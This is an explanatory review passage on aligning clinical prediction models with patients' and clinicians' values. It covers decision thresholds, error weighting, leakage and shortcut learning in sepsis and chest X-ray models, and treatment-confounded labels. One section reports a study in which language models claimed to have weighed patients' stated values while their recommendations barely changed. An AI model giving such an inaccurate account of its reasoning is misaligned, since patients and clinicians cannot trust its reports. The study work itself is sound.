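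The alerts beat both alternatives at any threshold between about 1.3% and 24%. The lower figure is the share of patients without an alert who have the disease (120 of 9,238), and the upper figure is the positive predictive value. People can therefore agree on using this alert even if one thinks a needed treatment does four times as much good as a needless one does harm and another thinks it does 70 times as much.

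Someone with a 1% threshold can still use the model. The table uses a fixed alert setting, but the hospital could lower that setting to flag everyone with a predicted risk above 1%. If the model is well calibrated, following those alerts will do at least as well on average as treating everyone.

The right values of H and B are hard to find. Yu and colleagues describe the standard gamble, in which an interviewer asks a person to choose between living for some years in a lesser state of health and taking a gamble. The gamble gives the same number of years in normal health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person has no preference, and that value of p measures how good the lesser state is to them. These interviews take time, and the answers depend on how the interviewer words the choice.

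Decision curve analysis plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so readers can look up their own without an interview. Choosing the range still requires judgement. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, uses 5% to 50%, which leaves out anyone whose threshold is 1%. Net benefit also depends on the label. If the label misses the patients who most need care, finding them adds nothing to the calculated benefit.

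### Weighting errors during training or afterwards

Once a hospital has decided that a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, its developers can penalise missed cases 99 times as heavily while training the model, or they can train the model to estimate plain probabilities and apply the ratio to its output. Weighting during training is common and seems like the better way to align a model with its users' values.

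Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this assumption. They trained neural networks to identify conditions in chest X-rays, emphasising one condition at a time by a ratio of 99 to 1. For comparison, they trained the same networks without weights and then adjusted the predictions. If q is the predicted probability of pneumonia, the adjusted prediction in the two-class case is

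99q / (99q + 1 − q).

Counting pneumonia 99 times as much turns a probability of 1% into 50%, so a rule that picks the more likely class will pick pneumonia whenever its real probability exceeds 1%. The researchers trained each version five times and scored both on new images. They used the weighted loss, which is the measure that weighted training is meant to minimise. It is an average prediction error in which the emphasised condition counts 99 times as much.

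| Emphasised condition | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Infiltration (denser areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |

Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower loss for all four conditions. For pneumonia, it did so in every run and at every stage of training. It also gave a lower weighted loss in two tests on everyday images, by 27% when the emphasised class was cats and by 15% when it was maple trees.

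Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating a classifier's two tasks: learning how likely each condition is, and choosing an answer given those likelihoods. Heavy weights produce the right choices but weaken the learning. With a 99 to 1 ratio, the best output is 92% for an image with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for an image with a 50% chance. These outputs are so close that training does little to teach the network to tell the two images apart.

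Decisions improved less than predicted probabilities did. The researchers also scored the classifications, giving more credit for correct answers on the emphasised condition. For pneumonia, applying weights afterwards raised this score from 0.292 to 0.309, but for an enlarged heart and for infiltration there was no difference on average. The researchers used the test images to pick the best stage of training, which makes both methods look better than they are. Most of their tests used only one extreme ratio, and Autor and colleagues concede that weighted training could in theory work better where the early learning is very easy. Their results don't justify ignoring the ratio, because unweighted networks without the adjustment did significantly worse on the weighted loss than networks trained with weights.

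Applying the ratio after training has another advantage for hospitals, regardless of these results. A ratio built into training applies to every patient, and changing it means retraining the model. If the model outputs plain probabilities instead, the threshold can differ between hospitals or patients while the model stays the same.

### Building clinical experience into a model

Clinicians may want a model to reflect their firm expectations about disease as well as their values, but an accurate model can violate those expectations. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using the records of 85,432 American men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer after a diagnosis in 2004 or 2005. Their model used 23 inputs to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of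 the patients were.

The model had an AUROC of 0.77, but some of its predictions made little clinical sense. With all other inputs held fixed, predicted survival sometimes rose as the tumour stage or the level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker of the disease, got worse. This happened even at values common in the data.

The team surveyed five clinicians about how each input should affect survival, then discussed with its main clinical collaborator the inputs on which most of them agreed. They settled on nine, including age, other illnesses, tumour stage and the appearance of the cancer cells. The team then retrained the model so that predicted survival could never rise as any of the nine increased. The retrained model's AUROC was still 0.77.

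To test whether the constraints reduced accuracy when data were scarcer, the team drew training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, 300 times at each size. The constrained models were more accurate than the unconstrained ones with 100 or 200 patients and about equally accurate with more. Constraints that contradicted clinical experience made the models less accurate.

The CoinRun agent had a similar problem. Its training reward couldn't distinguish between two goals, just as the records here couldn't distinguish between two models that behaved differently but predicted equally well. Researchers call this underspecification. It gives developers some freedom to choose the model that behaves more sensibly, but measuring accuracy on more patients from the same source won't necessarily settle the choice.

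Vallon and colleagues also asked whether clinicians could tell the models apart. Clinicians would need to be able to do this before developers could train risk models on their ratings, as developers do with language models. Six clinicians each compared predictions for 36 patients, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw one chart per model, showing the five inputs that had most influenced its prediction, but they didn't know how the models differed. The more the two explanations differed, the more likely clinicians were to choose the constrained model (p = 0.031). This evidence is weak because only one clinician assessed each patient and each model was trained on just 400 patients.

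The study aligned a model with what clinicians believe about prostate cancer. It didn't address how they or their patients weigh longer life against the side effects of treatment. The five clinicians could also share a mistaken belief, and a constraint based on that belief would keep the model from correcting it.

### Who sets the values, and whose are in the records

Yu and colleagues use the case of a 14-year-old boy to show how many people can have a stake in one prescription. The boy's height has always been at the 10th percentile, and doctors have found no cause for his short stature. In a stimulation test, his growth hormone peaks at 8 ng/L, which is below the American cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 used in many other countries. He could have daily hormone injections for two years. The boy might think that even a chance of two extra centimetres is worth the injections, while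 his doctor might question risking rare side effects when there is a good chance of little or no gain. His parents, the insurer that would pay for the drug and the company that sells it may each have a different view, and a perfect prediction of his adult height would not resolve the disagreement.

Values enter a model wherever someone makes a design choice. For the care-management algorithm, the manufacturer chose the label and the hospital chose the cut-off for automatic entry. Obermeyer and colleagues describe no stage at which patients could say what kind of help they wanted.

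Professional bodies sometimes take over this choice. Doctors estimate kidney function with an equation based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and the result affects who can join the waiting list for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate for Black patients because this brought it closer to direct measurements. Major hospitals began to object in 2020, partly because the adjustment could delay transplants. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy with equity. Yu and colleagues point out that the earlier choice to optimise accuracy was also a value judgement.

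Averaging everyone's preferences is not neutral. Surveys can measure how a population values different states of health, and panels can vote, but voting procedures have inherent limits and the result may not match what any particular patient wants. When a decision concerns a patient's own body, that patient's values should carry the most weight. They should carry less when the decision allocates something scarce, such as a place in a nursing programme, because giving it to one patient makes it unavailable to another. In those cases, the hospital or payer has to set a rule for everyone, and patients can reasonably expect a say in it.

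A model trained on past care learns the preferences that prevailed when people disagreed about treatment. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Cutler and colleagues, which found that doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment were the strongest predictor of regional differences in American health spending, ahead of patients' preferences and financial incentives. If that holds more widely, a model that learns to recommend what past patients received will mostly reproduce their doctors' beliefs. A model trained on spending will also reflect what insurers were willing to pay for.

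Patients' own aims are harder to find in the data. A record that shows no chemotherapy may not show whether the patient refused it or nobody offered it. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) ran an automated search of 98,759 notes written by community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The search flagged only 69 as likely to involve a decision that depended on the patient's preferences. Nobody has validated the search, so it may have missed many, but developers can't count on notes like these to supply patients' preferences.

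The usual substitute for patients' values is an outcome that every record contains. According to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, most algorithms that recommend treatments favour the one that maximises life expectancy, although some patients would rather have less pain. Values also change over time, which Yu and colleagues treat as a form of distribution shift. A model whose goal suited patients when developers built it can therefore develop a goal mismatch later, even if its predictions remain accurate.

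### The values that medical language models express

A language model can make recommendations without anyone choosing a threshold or writing down a ratio of harms, so researchers have to infer its priorities from what it recommends. Chandak and colleagues built a test for this from 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient against their will or let them go. Labels show how each option affects four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public good). Physicians reviewed every case and revised the labels in 36% of them.

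The researchers put each case to 12 language models ten times and to 25 American physicians once. They then used a regression to estimate how much weight each model or physician gave to each value. Repeatedly picking the option that favours autonomy over the other values, for instance, raises the estimated weight on autonomy.

In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. When asked the same question repeatedly, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians. This consistency becomes a concern when one model advises many patients. If a hospital uses one model, all of its patients get that model's priorities, whereas patients who see different doctors meet different priorities and can get a second opinion. Consistency isn't a fault in an individual adviser,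 and a physician who answered the same question ten times might be just as consistent.

Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range among the physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

These percentages depend heavily on the labels. When eight physicians relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of labels on average. Under the new labels, the models stayed in largely the same order by distance from the physicians, but only two of the 12 kept the same full ranking of the four values. The finding that some models are unusual is therefore more reliable than any claim about which value a given model ranks second or third. The physicians were also volunteers, mostly from academic centres. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 was among the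 outliers, partly funded the study.

A model's default priorities would matter less if it adapted to what patients say they want. Basu tested this by adding a statement from the patient to two case descriptions, one in oncology and one in cardiology. Some patients, for example, put quality of life ahead of length of life, and others did the opposite. Four models then rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

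In every trial, all four models' responses included a claim to have taken the patient's values into account. Yet their ratings moved by an average of only 13% to 27% of the maximum possible shift, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction the patient's statement implied, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so in five of eight conditions. Prompting GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't increase the shift. Prompting it to score each treatment against several criteria helped slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

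Basu presents the experiment as a pilot. It used only two cases, but a more basic limitation is that no one established how much the patients' wishes should have changed the recommendations. If one treatment is clearly best for a patient with chest pain, a small change may be correct. The models also rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, and no clinician checked the ratings. The experiment still shows that a model's claim to have considered a patient's wishes is poor evidence that those wishes affected the recommendation.

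How a question describes the decision-maker can also affect the model's answer. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models chose options favouring autonomy or beneficence more often when an individual or a medical team was deciding than when a committee was. Yu and colleagues got GPT-4 to argue the growth hormone case as the boy's doctor, his insurer or his parents. This flexibility could help a patient whose values differ from the default, but it would also let an insurer build its own priorities into a tool that patients take to be neutral.

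One response is to disclose which values a tool favours. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal by Isaac Kohane of Harvard and others for labels that would show, for instance, whether a tool favours lower costs, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. Basu's results suggest that one label per model would be too coarse, because GPT-5.2 rated its default recommendation at 4 in the cardiology case and 3 in the oncology case.

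### Leaving the weighing to people

Many clinicians would say that a model doesn't need the right values because it should only inform their judgement. *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine* argues that hospital doctors already weigh risks and benefits under uncertainty as part of their ethical duties, and that even very accurate AI will leave them uncertain about what is best for a particular patient. Yu and colleagues also conclude that AI makes guidance on values from a thoughtful physician more essential.

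Keeping values out of training is a good answer for a calibrated risk score. If two patients each have an 8% risk, their doctor can treat the one who is more afraid of the disease and monitor the one who is more afraid of the treatment. The results of Autor and colleagues suggest that doing so needn't make the predictions worse, and may make them better.

The answer works less well for an alert, because whoever set its threshold did part of the weighing before the doctor saw the patient. It also can't fix a poor label. For example, doctors' review of the care-management scores barely changed the share of Black patients in the programme. The answer works worst for language models, which tend to give recommendations instead of probabilities. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose between the two options, about 99% of responses still recommended one.

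Saying that "people" should decide is also too vague, because it doesn't specify whether that means doctors or patients. If doctors' beliefs have shaped care more than patients' preferences have, returning the decision to the doctor doesn't guarantee that the patient's values will count. The doctor has to ask the patient, and the tool has to let the doctor act on the answer. Developers can display the estimated risk next to any alert and let clinicians change the threshold for an individual patient. Where a hospital needs a single threshold for everyone, as with an automatic sepsis alert, it can publish the ratio of harms, from missed cases and false alarms, that it used to set the threshold, so that patients and staff can object.

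## Finding signals that will be missing when the model is needed

Even with a good label and an agreed threshold, a model can fail when clinicians need it if it relies on signals that appear only after they suspect a problem. For example, doctors order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection, so a model that uses the order as an input can predict sepsis well. But a warning would help most before anyone suspects an infection, when the order doesn't exist yet. The model's overall test results can hide how badly it performs during that period.

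In shortcut learning, a model comes to depend on something that accompanies the outcome in the training data, such as a doctor's order or a mark left by an X-ray machine, instead of the signs of disease its developers intended it to use. Training favours shortcuts because it only minimises prediction error. A single order can predict the outcome well, since it reflects what an experienced doctor noticed at the bedside.

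### Leaked answers and borrowed suspicion

Leakage is a simpler fault, in which developers train or test a model on information that nobody would have when it makes a prediction. Diagnosis codes are a common source because coders typically assign them for billing after the patient leaves hospital, as *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains.

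In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict death in hospital from an admission's diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The models had AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used many other inputs from the same records. The most predictive codes included those for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A code for a superficial injury to the cornea was also important in one model, perhaps because staff record minor complaints only when a patient is stable.

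MIMIC's documentation warns developers not to use an admission's diagnosis codes to predict what happens during that admission. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used the database, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs. The review covers only MIMIC, so it can't show how common the error is in hospitals' private data.

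Other leaks are harder to spot. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes developers who cut the records of patients with sepsis at its onset but keep the whole stay for everyone else. Patients usually come off a ventilator near discharge, so in these records that event indicates that a patient did not have sepsis. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) examines autism screening models whose inputs include a questionnaire that also determined the label, so a model trained this way just reconstructs the questionnaire's scoring rule.

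Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. If a doctor orders one at 10:00 and the model runs at 10:20, the order is already in the record, so the model can legitimately use it and checks for leakage won't flag it. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) call relying on such inputs dependence on existing clinical judgement, and argue that developers should test for it separately. Developers should always remove a leaked input, but whether they should keep the lactate order depends on the model's purpose. A model that ranks patients already under investigation can use the order, but an early warning model can't count on it, because the model is needed before a doctor suspects sepsis.

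In an appendix, Yang and colleagues show how an input can improve a model's predictions without telling the clinician anything. Let W be the outcome, V the ordinary inputs such as age and vital signs, A the clinicians' recorded actions, B what the treating clinician already believes, and S the model's output. The actions improve prediction if

I(W; A | V) > 0,

which means that someone who knows V becomes less uncertain about the outcome on learning A. Now suppose that the actions contain no information about the outcome beyond what V and B already provide. Then

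I(W; S | V, B) = 0.

The model's output therefore adds nothing to what the clinician could infer from her own belief and the other inputs. The assumption behind this can fail, for instance when the recorded action is a treatment that changes the outcome. The output could still help a colleague who has just come on shift and doesn't know what the first clinician suspects.

### How much test orders give away

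Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests among all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with the patient's odds of being alive three years later. For 118 of 174 tests, the time of day, day of the week and frequency of orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

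The timing of a blood test is informative because hospitals follow a routine. Staff usually draw blood in the early morning to have results ready for the ward round three or four hours later, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. A sample taken at another hour often means that someone was worried. The same review describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' blood sugar that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced it at least partly to more frequent sampling of sicker patients. Timing can matter more than the result. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts survive longer on average than patients whose counts were normal but came from tests at unusual times.

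Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also tested how well a model could predict outcomes from clinicians' actions without any measurements of the patient's body. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their fullest model used demographics, admission details and the first day's charges. It had the charge for a troponin test, for instance, but not the result, and it had no vital signs or clinical notes. Its AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a stay of a week or more and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. The best published models built on full records had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77.

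This comparison shows that a model could come close to the performance of the models with full records by relying on clinicians' actions, but not that those models got most of their accuracy that way. The two sets of models also came from different hospitals. The simplest versions, which used no charges, already captured most of the predictive signal, so some of the 0.89 reflects facts such as age rather than clinicians' suspicions.

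Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should have to beat these figures. That is a sensible minimum, but a model could pass by combining orders with a little physiology and still be of no use before the orders are placed. Relying on orders can also cause errors after they are placed. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and a normal result rules it out, a model that relies on the order may continue to show a high risk.

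### Testing Epic's first sepsis model before treatment

Epic's first sepsis model included antibiotics in its inputs, so researchers at the University of Michigan had reason to suspect that it depended on clinicians' actions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) analysed the model's scores from 77,582 hospitalisations between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital's alert threshold was 6.

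For each hospitalisation, the researchers took the highest score before a cut-off time, because an alert fires the first time a score crosses the threshold. They then moved the cut-off time earlier. The strictest version counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and before anyone ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
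|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figure of 0.87 has little clinical meaning because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The second row also includes many scores that came too late, since in 85% of hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. In the last row, the PPV of 5% is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis, so picking patients at random would have worked about as well.

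The researchers also tested each kind of order separately. The AUROC was 0.53 for scores before a blood culture order and 0.61 for scores before a fluids order. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect infection, so it makes sense that the AUROC fell most when scores after a culture order were excluded. The fluids cut-off was a weak test because it removed few scores. Fewer than a third of the patients with sepsis received an order for fluids, and the median order came four minutes after the patient met the criteria.

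The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* says that the model "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions". The evidence for this is less direct than the table suggests, because an earlier cut-off removes other data along with the signs of suspicion. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders in their records by the time they met the criteria but only 22 by the first sign of treatment, and any model might do worse with so much less data.

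To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. With the earlier cut-off, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Because the comparison model didn't use orders, its decline must have other causes, such as having fewer measurements. If those causes affected the Epic model equally, they would account for more than half of its drop, leaving about 0.06 for its dependence on orders. This is a rough estimate, because missing data can affect two models to different degrees. The comparison model may also depend slightly on clinical suspicion, since staff tend to check a patient's pulse more often when they are worried.

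The researchers also divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by how many orders their records contained when treatment started. In every group, the Epic model did worse before treatment than before patients met the sepsis criteria, though the gap shrank as the number of orders grew. This suggests that both explanations are partly right.

Unequal time windows may also lower the figures. Patients who never develop sepsis never meet the criteria, so in the second row of the table their highest scores would come from their whole stays, which lasted a median of 86 hours. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours. The highest of many scores will tend to be higher than the highest of a few, even if the patients are equally ill. This method suits a hospital that wants to know how many false alerts it will get per admission, but it is less suitable for testing whether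 the model can tell two patients apart at a given moment.

Whatever the cause, the model's scores before treatment failed to identify patients with sepsis, so it was not useful as an early warning at Michigan. Developers still need to know the cause, because a model that depends on orders needs different inputs, while one that lacks early data may need more frequent measurements. The result applies to one model at one hospital, and Yang and colleagues note that the AUROC of Epic's updated model fell by only about 0.02 in a similar test.

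Kamran and colleagues' strictest cut-off may also be too strict. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of hospitalisations, and 38% of lactate orders came from order sets, bundles of tests that a clinician requests together. If some of those orders were routine, clinicians may not have suspected sepsis yet, and the analysis excluded scores that could have helped.

### Chest drains and scanner marks

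The same problem occurs in medical images. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often insert a drain to remove the air, and the drain is visible on later X-rays. A model can therefore find many collapsed lungs by detecting drains, but patients with drains have already been diagnosed.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on detecting collapsed lungs. A model trained on a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The overall AUROC of such a model depends on how many treated patients the test set contains. In the NIH test set, 1,692 of the 2,665 images with a collapsed lung (63%) also show a drain.

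Newer models learn from radiologists' written reports as well as images, but they have the same weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo et al., 2025) tested six of them on two groups of images, one in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and one in which none did. Five models did better on the group with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure that reflects how many of the flagged images are flagged correctly. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had little performance to lose, since its AUROC for collapsed lungs on another dataset was 0.45, and chance is 0.5.

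Pedersen and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on top of one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap (AUROC 0.840 with drains, 0.812 without). The size of the gap is uncertain because software labelled the drains in images without a collapsed lung. The researchers checked five images by eye, and three that the software had marked as having no drain clearly contained one. Sourget and colleagues generated those labels for their own study, so their results share this uncertainty.

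Recording equipment can also help a model predict a diagnosis, even if no clinician suspected anything. PadChest, a public dataset from a hospital in Alicante, contains X-rays from two manufacturers' machines. In the part that Pedersen and colleagues used for training, 219 of 34,439 images from Philips machines showed a collapsed lung, compared with 29 of 34,683 from the other manufacturer's, a more than sevenfold difference in rate. Images from the other manufacturer's machines also have an "R" marker in the corner, so a model could lower its estimate of the chance of a collapsed lung whenever it detects that letter.

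The test results fit this explanation. The classifier's AUROC was 0.801 on the Philips images and 0.852 on the others, but 0.875 on both together. The combined figure can exceed both separate ones when the scores partly depend on which machine took the image, because that information helps only in comparisons between patients imaged on different machines. However, only four of the test images from the second manufacturer showed a collapsed lung, so the result may be partly due to chance. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier responded to the marker or to fainter differences in image noise.

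Developers can create this problem when they combine datasets. If most images of sick patients come from one collection and most images of healthy patients from another, any difference between the collections helps to predict the label, even if it isn't visible in the images. In an example from *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, patient numbers run in sequence by source, so a low number indicates disease. Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work in which models classified chest X-rays well with the lungs masked out.

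Drains and scanner marks need different remedies. The link between a scanner and a disease breaks when the hospital buys a new scanner or another hospital adopts the model, which is a form of distribution shift. The link between drains and collapsed lungs holds at almost any hospital, so more local images would only confirm it. The model fails on untreated patients because a model can be accurate overall without being able to find patients whom doctors have missed.

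### Auditing a model in four steps

Yang and colleagues' framework starts with a statement of what the model is for: which patients it covers, at what stage of care, which outcome it predicts and how far ahead. For example, a hospital might want a model that runs every hour on ward patients and predicts sepsis in the next 12 hours, before anyone suspects it. A developer or buyer can then audit the model in four steps.

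For each important input, the auditor asks why it was recorded. The reason may be routine monitoring, a fixed protocol or a clinician's suspicion. The table shows possible reasons for the sepsis model's inputs.

| Input | When it becomes available | What it may reveal besides the patient's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Age | At admission | Little |
| Heart rate | When staff record it | Extra readings can mean that staff are worried |
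| Lactate order | When a clinician places it | Someone may suspect sepsis |
| Lactate result | When the laboratory reports it | Someone ordered the test |
| Antibiotic | When a clinician prescribes it | Someone has decided to treat an infection |
| Diagnosis code for this stay | Usually after discharge | How the stay turned out |

The auditor needs help from people who know the record system and which tests each ward orders routinely.

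The auditor rebuilds each record as it stood at the time of prediction. A blood test may have separate timestamps for when a nurse drew the sample, when the laboratory finished and when the result appeared on the ward. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each item, because other timestamps can be misleading. For instance, coders add the "present on admission" mark to a diagnosis after they assign its code, even though the mark sounds like early information. The current database may also contain corrected values that clinicians could not have seen at the time. Ramadan and colleagues want papers to state briefly when each type of input became available.

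A recognition proxy is a recorded event that suggests clinicians already suspected the condition. The auditor chooses several proxies before seeing any results, then tests the model using only predictions made before each one. Notes that mention a suspicion come closest to the moment of recognition, but doctors often write them late or not at all. Test orders have clearer timestamps but may be routine, and treatments usually come after the decision the model was supposed to inform. Diagnosis codes and complication registry entries can appear days later.

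If the model does well before every plausible proxy, the case for using it as an early warning is much stronger. If it does well before antibiotics but not before cultures, it may still help clinicians decide on treatment once they have started investigating. The auditor also has to say how the analysis handles patients with no proxy. At Michigan, 6% of hospitalisations with sepsis had none of the four orders.

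Yang and colleagues warn against treating the difference between two AUROCs as a measure of how much clinical judgement contributed. An earlier cut-off also changes which patients remain, how common the outcome is among them and how far ahead the model has to predict. Where possible, the auditor should compare similar patients over the same prediction period.

To test whether a model relies on suspect inputs, the developer retrains it without orders, treatments and the times of tests, then compares both versions on the same patients at the same moments. If they perform equally well, the model doesn't need those inputs, and the simpler version is the safer choice. If the reduced version does much worse, the full model's performance depends on inputs that may be missing early on. The developer can also train a model on the suspect inputs alone, much as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did with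 charges.

This step can't remove all traces of a clinician's suspicion, because a worried clinician also asks for more frequent measurements, and the results stay in the data. Yang and colleagues add that a single comparison can't establish how much judgement contributed to the predictions. For example, two inputs may carry the same information, so removing either one changes nothing.

A developer can't delete a drain from an X-ray the way they would delete a column from a table, but they can make it useless as a clue. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses test sets with equal numbers of images in four groups: collapsed lung with and without a drain, and no collapsed lung with and without a drain. A model that only detects drains would do no better than chance on such a set. Reliable drain labels are again hard to get. For one dataset, the researchers labelled drains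 with a classifier that had an AUROC of 0.84, measured on just 60 images, and kept only its most confident results. *RoentMod* (2025) instead edits chest X-rays synthetically to expose shortcuts.

A model that fails the third or fourth step may still be worth using for patients whom clinicians are already investigating, as long as the hospital restricts it to those patients. The restriction matters most in places with few staff or little testing. Yang and colleagues point out that the clues the model relies on may be scarcest where clinicians most need support.

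### Checking a claim that the model was first

Vendors and researchers often report how long before the recorded onset of an illness a model raised the alarm. Yang and colleagues show why this figure can mislead. Let t_AI be the time of the alert, t_r the time of the recognition proxy and t_E the recorded time of the event. Then

t_E − t_AI = (t_r − t_AI) + (t_E − t_r).

Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 10:00, the model raises an alert at 11:00, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 14:00. The doctor acted four hours before the recorded onset, so although the alert came three hours before onset, it came an hour after the doctor had acted.

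A model can even have a perfect AUROC without ever identifying a patient before the clinician does. In Yang and colleagues' example, a clinician correctly judges which patients will develop a disease and orders a test for each of them. The model raises an alert whenever it finds the order. It identifies every patient who develops the disease and raises no false alarms. Its alerts may come days before the recorded event, but they always follow the clinician's decision. The order was already in the record when the model ran, so there is no leakage.

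A stronger claim is that a model recognised a deterioration that was already visible but that clinicians had not yet noticed. Yang and colleagues require such claims to be supported by evidence of when the deterioration became visible. Validated rules can sometimes provide this evidence. Otherwise, expert reviewers can judge each record using only what was available at the time. In their example, reviewers assess patients on the third day after major pancreatic surgery. They see the drain fluid and laboratory results available by 06:00, but not the model's output or what happened later. Patients who recovered are mixed in with patients who had complications, so that reviewers can't assume every patient had complications.

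Suppose the reviewers see nothing unusual in a patient's record at 06:00 and a clear problem at 10:00, with no assessment in between. The surgeon orders a scan at 13:00. An alert at 11:00 would support the claim that the model detected a visible problem before the surgeon acted. An alert at 05:00 would predict a problem that reviewers could not yet see. An alert at 08:00 would be ambiguous, because nobody knows whether the problem was visible by then. A model that alerts constantly will often alert before the surgeon acts, so the developer also has to report false alerts among all the patients reviewed.

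The framework is a proposal. Yang and colleagues analysed no patient data, and the cost of the reviews and how far reviewers would agree remain to be tested for each use. Even a careful study can show only that an alert came before a recorded action. A surgeon may have worried about the patient for two hours before ordering the scan, and that worry may have prompted some of the measurements the model used. A hospital that only wants to know whether a model can predict sepsis before the first culture does not need the reviewers and can start with the four-step audit.

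## Predicting outcomes that treatment has already changed

Clinicians' actions affect a model's labels as well as its inputs. If a patient survives because a doctor treated her quickly, her record shows only that she survived, and a model trained on many such records will predict low risk for patients like her. That prediction is correct as long as doctors keep treating those patients the same way, but it becomes dangerous when someone takes it as a reason to treat them less.

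More records would not help, because they would describe outcomes under the same care. This is a goal mismatch, because the doctor wants to know what would happen if she withheld treatment, but the label shows what happened when her colleagues gave it. Once a hospital acts on the predictions, it also causes a concept shift, because patients with the same inputs get different treatment than before and have different outcomes.

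### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s, Gregory Cooper, Rich Caruana and colleagues compared machine-learning methods for predicting which patients would die of pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which reduced their death rate to below average. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

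Testing the rule on past patients would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the records really did survive more often.

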